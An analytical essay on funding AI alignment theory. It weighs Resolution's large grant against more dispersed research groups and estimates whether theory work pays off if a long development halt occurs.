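Resolution's $160 million grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. But the grant puts much of the new money into one organization, which hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution's founders argue that separate groups exchange ideas too slowly. If groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they can do so only six times before it arrives.

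People who talk every day may also come to share blind spots. Resolution's founders think safety research at AI companies has already narrowed to too few approaches, and they worry that the same could happen to them. They plan to give each research director substantial freedom over hiring and research direction, and Resolution has a small budget for grants to outsiders. They also admit that they may hire experienced people who would otherwise have founded other groups. A funder who wants independent starting points may gain more from an organization such as RESI, which begins from cryptography, than from another team inside Resolution.

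### Is a small chance worth paying for?

A low chance of finishing in time doesn't by itself mean theory is not worth pursuing. MIRI applies the same reasoning to its own policy work, which it considers very unlikely to succeed. Whether theory is worth pursuing depends on what else the same people and money could achieve.

The chance of a delay can dominate that comparison. Suppose the theory needs 17 more years and there is a 5 percent chance that AGI takes at least that long without a halt. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a 20-year halt, the theorists have enough time in 14.5 percent of cases rather than 5 percent, and most of those cases involve a halt. If the finished theory has a 10 percent chance of being very useful, as Dewey estimated for MIRI's, the overall chance of success is about 1.5 percent. Even a chance that low could be worth tens of millions of dollars to someone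 who thinks extinction is the likely alternative.

If the work is serial, it would be a mistake for a funder to wait until a halt begins to pay for theory, because no later spending could replace the lost years. Each year of real progress made now shortens the halt needed by a year, and governments are more likely to keep up a halt for 10 years than for 17.

Extra money also achieves the most where there is little already. When the Alignment Project began, the UK government quoted Irving calling alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time", but money is becoming less scarce. Resolution expects much more funding from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public, and its founders say a shortage of experienced researchers is one of the obstacles to spending it. A person who could lead an original line of research is therefore probably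 harder to replace than another million dollars.

Unfinished work can be useful for more than handing over to AI. Resolution's founders think partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. For example, learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training, while research on supervising AI might show what to teach it. They will also look for obstacles that show alignment is difficult, and they stayed independent of the AI companies partly because it's "easier to be loud from the outside". A proof that a popular method can't guarantee safety would be the kind of technical argument Thiergart thought regulators lacked.

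None of this helps if the theory needs 50 more years, no halt lasts that long, and the partial results have no use. In that case, running sixty projects is no better than running one, because none can succeed. Theory is a much better investment for someone who thinks a long halt is possible, which should include anyone campaigning for one. MIRI is campaigning for a halt but does little of the research itself, so if it succeeds, other organizations will have to supply most of the theorists.
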